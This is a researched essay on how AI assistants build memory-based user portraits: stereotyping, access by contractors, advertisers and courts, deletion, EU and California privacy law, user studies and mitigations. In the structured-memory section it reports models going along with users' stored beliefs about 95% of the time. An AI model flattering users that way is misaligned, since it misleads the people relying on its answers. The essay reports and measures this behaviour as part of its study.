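*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tests two situations with models that listen to speech. In the first, users ask the model to take their age or gender into account. In the second, they don't ask and it isn't relevant. When the models received this information explicitly as well as through the voice, they got better at tailoring on request but also stereotyped more. A benchmark that tested only the first situation would have recorded the improvement and missed the increase in stereotyping.

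Even this doesn't show whether a particular person is better served. To find out, researchers would have to let people compare answers without telling them which ones were tailored to their group, and report the results separately for those who don't fit the group's usual pattern. If tailoring pleases most women but makes answers worse for the 40% who want technical explanations, the average won't show it. Kantharuban and colleagues used invented users, and Zhong and colleagues used old survey answers, so neither team could ask people what they preferred. Returning PRISM participants did compare answers, and they didn't prefer assistants that had their personal details in the prompt.

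Spotify's test with strangers' portraits suggests a stricter version. A researcher could give the assistant either the user's own portrait or that of a stranger of the same age, gender and country. If users clearly prefer the answers based on their own portrait, it has captured something about them as individuals, whereas if they like both sets of answers equally well, it has added nothing beyond those three traits.

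## Who can see and use a portrait, and what the law says

In Robin's history, the sore knee comes up in one message among many. In the portrait, it takes up half a sentence, next to guesses about Robin's age and family. A portrait can therefore expose someone more than the logs do, even if the logs contain every fact in it.

A portrait takes minutes to read, while the history behind it can take hours. Anyone holding a large collection of portraits could also search it for "in debt" and find people who never typed those words, because a summariser had inferred that they were in debt.

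Portraits also carry information from one context to another. Robin mentioned the knee to get advice about running, but the portrait's line about it may also be in the system prompt when Robin asks for help with a job application. A saved note can also outlast the chat it came from.

### The provider and its contractors

The company that runs an assistant holds the portrait, and people working for it may read it. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. They summarise what the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible answers. Their dashboard hides the username but sometimes shows a "user memories summary" above the prompt. This portrait describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and, in some cases, where they may live.

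OpenAI told Cox that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before contractors see a conversation, but the company acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers. Even if the filter caught every name, the summary could still contain enough details to identify someone, as with Garimella's Berlin engineer.

*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Anthropic also has people review chats from users who switch the setting on, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Portraits can also become training material. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off.

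### What deletion removes

ChatGPT has several controls that sound like deletion, and most of them leave something behind. OpenAI describes these effects:

| What the user does | What changes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The chat goes | A saved memory made from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it | Mentions in old chats, and a log for up to 30 days |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the fact less | The original source |
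| Turns memory off | ChatGPT stops personalising from memory | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns it back on |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what it learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and any saved memories |

To remove a single fact from ChatGPT, a user may have to look for it in the memory summary, saved memories, current and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Even with memory turned off, OpenAI can still use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. A temporary chat never creates or updates memories, but if the user later saves it, it becomes an ordinary chat that ChatGPT can draw on.

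How long Google and Anthropic keep chats depends partly on how the chats are used. In late 2025, Google deleted Gemini activity after 18 months by default, but once human reviewers had seen a chat, Google could keep it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. Anthropic kept chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, and otherwise removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

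Users mostly have no way to check such promises. The test by Jarin and colleagues is a reason for caution, because ChatGPT could still recall most of the planted details after the researchers deleted the conversations.

### Advertisers

OpenAI began testing ads on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in the United States on 9 February 2026. If a user has personalised ads and memory turned on, ChatGPT may use memories and recent chats to choose an ad, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Advertisers can thus benefit from a portrait without reading it, since they receive only totals such as views and clicks, not chats, memories or names.

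In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (2026), Cox describes buying two ads to test the system. OpenAI let him supply "context hints" describing relevant conversations, and he asked for people discussing privacy or current technology. Advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches with its users. An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matches to show ads to the people on a list, so nobody can use this tool to reach one named person. Advertisers can use smaller lists only to exclude people.

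Totals don't prevent every leak. Someone who clicks on an ad arrives at the advertiser's website, which can record the visit. If the advertiser had asked to show the ad in conversations about debt, it could guess what the visitor had been discussing. The guess may be wrong, because OpenAI treats such hints as guidance, not exact rules.

OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics. But this rule applies to the conversation beside the ad, so a health problem that ChatGPT remembers from an earlier chat, such as a sore knee, may still influence an ad in a chat about holidays.

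The rules are stricter in Europe, where ChatGPT was due to start showing ads in late August, according to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026). *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's European privacy policy relies on consent for personalised ads, which can draw on past chats, and on the company's "legitimate interest" for generic ones. If a user declines personalisation, ChatGPT chooses ads based on the current topic and a few details such as general location and device, according to *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI did not offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area at first.

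In October 2025, Meta announced that from December it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram. A chat about hiking could lead to ads for boots in a different app. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion and politics to choose ads, and it initially excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

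### Connected apps, researchers and courts

Connected apps such as Gmail mainly supply material for a portrait, but an assistant can also send information about the user to other services. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as a location or diet, to write a better web search. A search for vegetarian restaurants in Half Moon Bay would give the user's diet and location to the search engine's operator. An assistant that books tables or buys shoes has to share more. Disconnecting an app stops future access but doesn't erase past conversations that used its content.

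Researchers usually get portraits from users who donate them. The users in the audits by Dash and colleagues and by Garimella agreed to donate their data, but the partners, children and coworkers mentioned in the notes did not.

Courts can override a company's deletion rules. In May 2025, in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. This requirement ended in September 2025. In November, the court ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations suing it 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

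Those orders concerned logs, but a court could also ask for a portrait if it were relevant to a case. Lawyers could read a portrait faster than the logs, but it could mislead them. For example, a summariser might turn a user's question about a friend's drinking into "has a drinking problem". That line might then come up in the user's custody dispute, and the original chat might no longer exist to correct it.

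### Other people with access to the account

A partner, parent or thief who opens someone's ChatGPT account can read the memory summary or ask the chatbot what it remembers. The "Sources" list under some answers points to the chats, files or emails that a remembered detail came from. A user can lock a sensitive chat, but that doesn't remove details from it that are already in ChatGPT's memory.

Sharing an account also causes errors. Some participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues found inferences about themselves that were based on another person's use of the same account.

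### How people react to the inferences

Monteiro and colleagues had 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States load their chat histories into the inference software described earlier. Each participant picked six inferences that stood out, and the software added the six it rated most sensitive among the rest. One participant had only 11 inferences, so the study covers 215 in total.

Participants mostly reacted with curiosity, and one compared the tool to a journal. On a five-point scale, participants averaged 4.3 for feeling interested, 1.7 for feeling upset and 4.0 for comfort with the inferences. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

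Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were also surprising. The 12 inferences they rated high for intrusiveness but low for surprise had an average comfort rating of 3.2, compared with 1.7 for the 23 they rated high for both. One woman didn't dispute the software's inference that she might be socially isolated, but it unsettled her that this could be inferred from her chats.

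Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences that they considered inaccurate and 15 that they considered accurate. In one of the inaccurate cases, a person had pasted in a job advert, and the software treated a detail from it as a fact about the applicant. One of the accurate inferences was about legal records and gender identity. Participants also judged that 23 of the 166 inferences they rated accurate were not useful for the system to know.

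Participants also rated how comfortable they would be with three uses of each inference:

| Who would use it, and for what | All inferences | Interests | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Outside tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

Even the nine participants who were most concerned about privacy rated the platform 3.56 on average. Many saw the platform as a partner they had chosen and advertisers as outsiders to that relationship. Some feared that advertisers would exploit vulnerabilities such as a health problem.

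The percentages are rough because the study had only 18 participants. If 14 of 18 felt uncomfortable at least once, the true share among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 91%. The participants were young, very familiar with AI and willing to upload their histories, so the study probably underestimates how uneasy the public would be. The questions also paired each recipient with one purpose, so we can't tell from the scores whether people object to advertisers seeing their portraits or to the portraits being used for advertising. Half of the participants found "third-party tools" too abstract to judge separately. The gap between the platform and the other recipients is large enough to take seriously, but the exact scores matter less.

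In *The Neighborhood* (2026), Yu, Símon and Wilson ran a larger experiment in which people saw a model's profile of them. They asked 262 people to try a new social network, without revealing that its other users were bots or that the study was about profiling. After at least five minutes of posting, liking and following, participants learned that OpenAI's GPT-4o could infer their traits from what they had done, and 218 chose to see the result.

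Participants described correct guesses with words such as "impressed", "intrigued" and "freaked out". Some were pleased when the model underestimated their age. Afterwards, 57% of respondents said they expected to think more carefully about what they did online.

Yu and colleagues' results are mixed, although they call the profiling highly accurate. GPT-4o's guesses matched participants' records at the recruitment site for 78% of genders but only 43% of age brackets. Participants rated its guesses about their region fairly highly, but some had typed their location into their profiles. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone changed their behaviour.

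Both experiments suggest that people tend to find a model's guesses about them interesting when they see them in private and can stop at any time. Neither experiment tested how people feel when an employer or a former partner sees those guesses.

### When a portrait counts as personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information "relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The information can be false, and it can come from someone else. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that the definition covers opinions and assessments, including the examiner's comments. "Robin is a mother in her thirties" is therefore Robin's personal data even though a summariser made it up.

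The law defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, interests, behaviour or personal preferences. Writing a portrait from someone's chats closely fits this definition. Companies may profile people only if they have a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's interests don't outweigh.

Article 9 gives stronger protection to special-category data, which companies may not process unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. This category includes data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation. It is difficult to decide whether it also includes facts that can only be inferred.

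The Court of Justice has mostly answered yes:

- *OT* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish declarations of their private interests. The court held that publishing a partner's name can indirectly reveal sexual orientation, so the protection applies.
- *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) concerned the data Facebook collected about visits to other websites, such as dating sites. The court held that it doesn't matter whether the information revealed is correct, or whether the company was trying to obtain it.
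- *Lindenapotheke* (2024) concerned a German pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon. The court treated the orders as health data, even though a customer might be buying for somebody else.

The pharmacy case is similar to Robin's. A parent or coach could ask about someone else's sore knee, just as a customer could order medicine for a relative. Under the court's reasoning, "has chronic knee pain" is probably health data whether or not Robin has it.

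These rulings create a problem for chatbot companies, because almost any long chat history reveals something sensitive. The court also said in the Meta case that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item can bring the whole set under the prohibition. In the audit by Dash and colleagues, more than half of the people with notes had at least one sensitive item. The court has not yet ruled on a chatbot's memory, so it is unclear how much companies must do to comply. Asking for explicit consent is the clearest way, and filtering out sensitive subjects by default, as Claude does, leaves a company with less to justify.

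### When redacted logs stop being personal data

The GDPR doesn't apply to data that nobody can reasonably link to a person. Removing names isn't always enough to meet this standard, which covers every means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that whether information counts as personal data can depend on who holds it. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, had collected comments from people affected by the failure of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court said the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no reasonable way of identifying the writers. They were still personal data for the agency, because it could match the codes to the names.

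The court also held that when an organisation collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it. It said this duty depends on whether the organisation itself can identify the people concerned. Constantin applies this to OpenAI's contractors and concludes that the duty arose when OpenAI collected the conversation, whether or not a contractor could work out who wrote a prompt.

Language models make it harder to claim that a recipient has no reasonable way of identifying someone. Zaman and Garimella found that gender and country often remain after redaction, but those two facts alone don't identify anyone. A portrait is riskier because it gathers more identifying details in one place. Logs that were anonymous in practice when reading them took days may no longer be anonymous now that a model can condense them and search the web in minutes.

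### What people can demand

The GDPR gives people several rights over data about them, and each is awkward to apply to a portrait:

| Right | What it provides | Difficulty with a portrait |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of the data, its purposes and its recipients | The user may not know that other guesses exist beyond the visible summary |
| Correction (Article 16) | Changes to inaccurate or incomplete data | Some claims are too vague to disprove |
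| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion in certain cases, such as when the person withdraws consent | The remaining chats may produce the same claim again |
| Objection (Article 21) | A way to challenge processing that relies on legitimate interests, and an absolute right to stop direct marketing | The general right doesn't apply if the company relies on consent or a contract |
| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Protection from decisions made only by software, if they have legal or similarly serious effects | A tailored answer rarely has such effects |

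The right of access covers the data itself, so it also applies to details that ChatGPT's memory page leaves out.

Article 22 would matter more if a lender or an employer relied on a portrait. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans. The court held that calculating a score can be an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a company that sold portraits to landlords couldn't necessarily avoid the rule by leaving the final decision to them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court added that people can demand an understandable explanation of how such a system used their data. A model that writes "seems unreliable" after reading 400 chats may not be able to give one.

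### Changes under discussion in the EU

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments that included changes to the GDPR. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as a way to cut companies' compliance costs. The most important change for portraits and redacted logs was to the definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would not count as personal data for an organisation that had no reasonable means of identifying the person.

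The EU's member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The privacy group noyb still objects to other parts of the text, which it says create "massive loopholes for AI" (noyb, *AI*).

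The member states' position isn't law, because they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. In mid-November the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as planned (topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*). It also reported on a study by a trade-union institute, which found that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. The site noted that Uber drivers had used access requests to defend their rights at work. Audits of chatbot memory also depend on this right of access.

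### How California treats inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, behaviour, attitudes or abilities, among other things. Such a profile is very similar to a portrait. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see these inferences even if the business generated them internally or drew them from public information. The business doesn't have to reveal how its algorithm works if that is a trade secret.

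The protection is weaker in other ways. A business generally doesn't need consent or another legal basis before it draws an inference, so protection depends largely on the person objecting later. Californians can ask a business to correct inaccurate information, but the right to deletion covers information the business collected *from* them. A company could argue that it didn't collect "has chronic knee pain" from Robin, because its own model produced the line.

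Californians can also limit what a business does with their sensitive information, but only if the business uses it to infer characteristics about them. A business whose summariser looks for hidden preferences would have trouble denying that it does this.

### Wrong inferences and people without accounts

A legal right to correction is of little use to someone who doesn't know about the mistake. The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that users can easily spot a wrong fact they once stated but find it much harder to notice a wrong assumption, which can shape every later answer. Robin might see longer explanations of childcare and never connect them with the word "mother".

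If Robin finds the error, deleting the line may not be enough, because the model could infer the same thing from the school fundraiser chats when it next rewrites the portrait. A lasting correction would have to record that Robin has no children, a fact Robin never wanted to share with the company. Robin could delete the chats instead, but would also lose the spreadsheet advice in them.

Some claims in a portrait are hard to challenge as inaccurate. A person can prove their age but can't easily prove that they don't "value learning and growth". A company might also say that a line with 60% confidence accurately records an uncertain estimate. The GDPR lets people add a statement to incomplete data and restrict the use of data while the company checks a disputed fact. Either option would help if assistants offered it for individual lines.

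In other cases, the user has no written statement to correct. The models tested by Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández inferred the user's race or gender during the conversation without writing it down. Even if a user cleared all stored memory, the model could make the same inference from their next messages.

Copies of a wrong claim are also hard to correct. If a company has sent the claim to a contractor or an app, the GDPR requires it to pass on the correction unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The user can ask who received the claim, but would struggle to find out whether any of them corrected their copy.

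People without an account are in the weakest position. Alice's manager and Maria, the engineer's pregnant wife in Garimella's example, have rights over data that identifies them. The GDPR generally requires a company that gets data about people from someone else to inform those people, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort. A chatbot company would probably rely on this exception, since contacting everyone its users mention would be an enormous and intrusive task.

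If the manager suspects there is a note and asks for a copy, the company would have to search other people's accounts for someone who may appear there only as "my boss". Handing over the right note, if the company found it, could expose Alice's health and her private complaints, and the GDPR's right of access must not harm the rights of others. California's law contains a similar limit. Alice can delete the note herself, but the manager can't use the GDPR to make her, because it doesn't apply to what she does for purely personal reasons.

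## Ways to make portraits more accurate and less revealing

Wrong claims are hard to remove from a portrait, so it is easier to prevent them by changing what the summariser reads or what it may write. Later checks can catch some of the remaining errors. Most of these remedies have a drawback, usually extra time or the loss of useful detail.

### Giving the summariser less

Withholding demographic facts from a summariser prevents it from copying them into a portrait. Kirk and colleagues gave their summariser each person's demographics, although it probably didn't need them to describe how people choose between chatbot answers, which was the portraits' purpose. Participants didn't prefer the assistants that had such details in their prompts, so leaving them out would probably have done little harm.

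Removing the facts doesn't stop a model from guessing them, as the "she" in Robin's portrait shows. The prompt therefore also has to rule out guesses, for example by telling the summariser to use the person's name instead of a pronoun. The disadvantage is that people who want their background taken into account, such as a student looking for a historically Black college, have to bring it up themselves.

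### Asking the user

An assistant can also ask users what they want. In the earlier example of a thousand chatbot users, an assistant that knew everyone's gender still gave 350 people the wrong version of a medical explanation. Suppose it asks each user which version they want, 800 reply, and the 200 who don't are given the technical version. If those 200 are typical of all the users, the technical version is wrong for 45% of them, or 90 people.

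The wording of a question affects privacy. An assistant can learn what it needs for a recipe by asking "Should this recipe be vegetarian?" instead of "Are you vegetarian?", which would produce a lasting fact about the user. Asking makes most sense when the answer will affect many later replies.

### Rewriting messages before sending them

Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts the note ChatGPT might save from a message, warns the user about sensitive content and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it offers "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" in place of "I really need to quit smoking cannabis."

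Two researchers rated 78% to 84% of the predictions, depending on the version of the tool, as highly similar to the notes ChatGPT had saved. To test the rewrites, the team took about 36 messages that had led to a note and asked GPT-4o whether the original or the rewrite tied the user less closely to personal actions. GPT-4o picked the rewrite 94.4% of the time for the version with extra training, and every time for the version given only examples in its prompt. The two researchers broadly agreed, and judged that 87% to 91% of the rewrites were still useful.

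Dash and colleagues describe this as preventing attribution in over 94% of cases, but they only tested whether the rewrite was less revealing than the original. They didn't check whether ChatGPT would still have saved a note, and it might well have. In the same data, a user asked what a line by Schopenhauer meant, without mentioning themselves, and ChatGPT saved a note that the user was exploring the philosopher's ideas. The impersonal question about cannabis could lead to a similar note.

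The tool also has to read every message before ChatGPT does. The researchers ran it on their institute's own servers, but a commercial version could give one more company access to the user's messages.

People are poor at spotting for themselves what a language model could infer from a comment. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults short invented comments, each of which let a language model infer one of eight traits, such as age, income or occupation. Each participant read four comments and rated how likely a model was to infer each trait. They recognised the trait at risk 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. Only 8% of participants got all four right. Another 14% missed all four, about the share that guessing would produce. Location was the easiest trait to recognise and occupation the hardest.

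After learning which trait a model could infer, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four of their comments and 28% about none, though the comments weren't about their own lives. Participants then tried to rewrite each comment so that the model could no longer infer the trait, and succeeded 28% of the time. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details, succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced them with placeholders and 12% when it used more general words. Both figures cover only the 78% of comments where Rescriber found anything to remove, so its success rates across all comments were nearer 19% and 9%.

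A rewrite had to change the actual clue to work. One comment began "MBA felt right". Replacing "MBA" with "Getting my degree" hid the writer's qualification, but keeping "MBA" and deleting "career-wise" didn't. Wang and colleagues sorted 124 of the participants' rewrites by strategy:

| Strategy | Rewrites that used it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording without changing the facts | 60% | 37% |
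| Deleting details | 33% | 63% |
| Using more general terms | 19% | 67% |
| Making the statement ambiguous | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

Some rewrites used several strategies. These success rates are mostly above 28% because the researchers tried to pick equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites, so only the ranking of the strategies is very informative. The ranking is rough for the last two strategies, which appeared in about a dozen rewrites each.

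Some of the clues were very weak. In one case, the task was to stop a model from concluding from the comment "Finally mastered sorting laundry correctly!" that the writer was single. The problem there is the model's guess rather than the comment, which few users would think of rewording.

Hiding traits is even harder in real chats, because nobody tells users which trait to hide and a portrait can draw on hundreds of messages. In the study by Zaman and Garimella, a model could often guess gender and country even after redaction. Rewriting messages is worthwhile for hiding a specific secret, such as a diagnosis, but is unlikely to hide broad traits.

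### Holding the summariser to the evidence

Developers can tell the summariser to write only what the history supports and leave everything else blank. Fucci and colleagues used such a prompt, and the profiles they checked contained only small mistakes. Models also made few incorrect claims when Sun and colleagues asked them directly for inferences they could justify. But neither team compared strict and loose prompts on the same summariser and the same people, so it is unclear how much the strict wording helps.

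Sun and colleagues also propose labelling every stored claim as stated, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. Assistants would then treat inferences without a link as hypotheses. The researchers haven't tested this.

Monteiro and colleagues built a working prototype that links each inference about a user to the observations behind it, and those observations to the user's own messages. One participant could trace a supposed interest in acting to a brainstorming session for a course. Participants used the evidence to tell whether the model had misread the context or invented something, and to decide what they would want to correct. The study didn't test whether this makes later portraits more accurate.

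Many memory systems lose the link between a fact and its source. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that Mem0 loses a fact's source when it updates the fact and that Memobase deletes its sources, while Zep and Hindsight keep the link. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, proposes that systems also record how long each memory is valid and whether it conflicts with others.

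Links create a privacy risk, since anyone who obtains the portrait and can open its links can use them to find the most revealing messages. But a system that records which claims came from a chat could delete those claims along with the chat.

Labeling a claim "unverified" may also fail to influence the assistant that reads it. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave five models invented memories and had them decide whether to grant people access to a computer system. Two memory products had turned every hedged remark in the test into a flat statement, and the models acted on flat statements. The models mostly discounted a claim when the sentence itself included "probably", but a separate "unverified" label was much less reliable. Models told to distrust the memory refused to decide even when it was correct.

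The result suggests putting the doubt into the sentence itself, though these memories weren't portraits. "Robin may run regularly" is probably safer than "Robin runs regularly" with the label "inferred". The choice of word also matters, because most of the models treated statements with "reportedly" as plain facts.

A system could set an expiry date on claims that are true only for a while. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted information that was useful for one task to disappear afterwards, and the researchers propose such a control but did not test it. OpenAI's dreaming process instead rewrites a planned trip as a past one, which keeps the portrait accurate but leaves a record of the trip that an expiry date would remove. A wrong expiry date could do real harm, for example if an assistant deleted a user's nut allergy from its records after six months, so the assistant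 should ask the user whether facts like that still hold before deleting them.

### Checking and editing the result

Sun and colleagues recommend an outside check because a model's own audit doesn't reliably show whether it is more careful than other models. Suppose 12 of 100 claims are unsupported, about the rate that Li and colleagues found in Bluesky profiles. If a second model caught nine in ten of these and wrongly rejected one in 20 of the supported claims (both rates are invented), it would remove about 11 unsupported claims and 4 supported ones, leaving roughly one unsupported claim among 85. Any real checker would also delete some useful details. It would need the user's history, so if another company ran the checker, that company would have access to the history too.

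The instructions given to a fact checker can reduce privacy. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) includes a prompt for verifying facts before a system stores them. The prompt requires facts to contain specifics such as names, dates, numbers or locations, which are useful for answering questions but also make a person easier to identify. It also gives the checker a question and the candidate facts but not the conversation, so the checker has little basis for judging whether the facts came from it.

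Users can catch errors that no checker can, because they know whether a well-supported claim is true. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that Google has begun letting people see, correct and delete what its Gemini chatbot remembers. The feature is officially for adults in the United States with a Google AI plan, although it also worked on a free account elsewhere.

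Users can correct ChatGPT's summary page too, but it doesn't show everything ChatGPT remembers. They can't correct claims the page omits, and if they find no mistakes on it, they may assume there is nothing to correct. The omitted claims could be the ones they would most want to know about, since OpenAI may leave out details it considers unsuitable for the summary.

A note the user can't see could also bring back a deleted claim the next time the portrait is rewritten. Users can ask the chatbot what else it remembers, but that works best if they already know what to ask about. Jarin and colleagues knew because they had planted the details themselves. The "Sources" list under an answer may also omit some of what shaped that answer.

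Robin could get the word "mother" removed by giving the system a rule such as "Don't guess Robin's family situation". This would be more private than telling the company that Robin has no children, if the summariser followed the rule every time it rewrote the portrait.

### Keeping contexts apart

A portrait causes fewer problems if the assistant uses only the parts relevant to the conversation. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tested a weaker version of this idea on seven models. They sorted stored memories under headings such as health, employment and finance, but still put the whole list in the prompt. The tests included 200 cases in which memories from one area of life could wrongly influence an answer about another, and 100 in which at least one memory was helpful.

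| What the model received | Memories leaked into unrelated answers | Failed to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| List under fixed headings | about 50% | 24.4% |
| List under headings adapted to the user | about 47% | 20.7% |
| Only memories similar to the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Adapted headings are an easy improvement because they reduced leakage in every model without losing useful memories, but nearly half the answers still leaked. Passing on only similar memories reduced leakage much more but lost most of the helpful ones. None of the sorted lists reduced flattery much. In the cases designed to test it, models went along with the user's stored beliefs about 95% of the time with sorted lists and 96.5% of the time with the unsorted list. The cases contained at most about 16 memories on average, and sorting may be harder with hundreds.

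Headings leave everything in the prompt. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that a memory there can detectably affect a model's output even if the model never repeats it, so keeping the memory out is safer. ChatGPT offers a project-only memory, which lets chats in a project draw on each other but shares nothing between them and chats outside the project. Users can also make a temporary chat "Unpersonalized", though they have to decide before it starts. These options also keep out useful facts. Someone who mentions a nut allergy in a project about health would probably want it to reach a chat about recipes.

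### Robin's portrait, corrected

After these steps, the system's stored version of the eight-claim portrait could look like this:

| Claim | Label and source | Where it applies | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin asked for short answers. | Stated, in the request itself | All chats | When Robin changes it |
| Offered two answers four times, Robin chose the longer one three times. | Observed, from the four choices | All chats | When Robin settles the conflict |
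| Robin asked for help debugging a spreadsheet for a school fundraiser. | Stated, in the spreadsheet chat | Fundraiser project | After the fundraiser |
| Robin asked for a vegetarian recipe for guests on Saturday. | Stated, in the recipe chat | Cooking | On Sunday |
| Robin has been for a run and may run regularly. | Stated, then inferred, from the running chat | Exercise | After six months, unless Robin mentions running again |

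The label "observed" is an addition, because the labels that Sun and colleagues propose don't clearly cover behaviour. Before Sunday, an assistant helping Robin with a recipe would receive only this:

> Robin asked for short answers, but chose the longer of two answers three times out of four. The reason is unclear. Start with a short answer and offer more detail. Robin asked for a vegetarian recipe for guests on Saturday.

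The corrected version leaves open which length Robin prefers. Robin may want short answers except to technical questions, or the longer answers may just have been better. The assistant could find out by asking, "Do you want short answers to technical questions too?"

The revised portrait leaves out "is a mother in her thirties" and "is vegetarian" because nothing in the history supports them. It also leaves out the claim that Robin is comfortable with spreadsheets, since asking for help with one could equally mean the opposite.

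"Asked about a sore knee after a run" would be accurate and would help an assistant avoid suggesting hill sprints next week. But it is health information, so this version omits it unless Robin agrees to store it. The line about running still links to the message about the knee as its source, so anyone who can open that link will find the health information.

### What fewer guesses cost

A system that removed every stereotype and fabrication would still keep more than half of the claims in Sun and colleagues' benchmark. About a quarter of the claims restated what the user had said, and another third or so were reasonable inferences. Sun and colleagues argue that eliminating over-inference would mean eliminating personalisation, because so few claims were restatements, but these figures suggest that less would be lost.

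Removing some inferences may not make a portrait less useful. Monteiro and colleagues found that people tended to be more comfortable with inferences they considered useful (a correlation of 0.61), and many of the inferences that made them uncomfortable were wrong. Privacy and usefulness conflict more when the information is accurate. Leaving out the information about Robin's knee, for example, protects Robin but makes the running advice worse.

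Strict portraits affect new users most, because after three messages a portrait may contain almost nothing, and the assistant has to give a generic answer. That answer may suit some users better than others, since the default recommendations in the study by Kantharuban and colleagues resembled those for white users. A few optional questions at the start could restore some of the tailoring for people willing to answer them.
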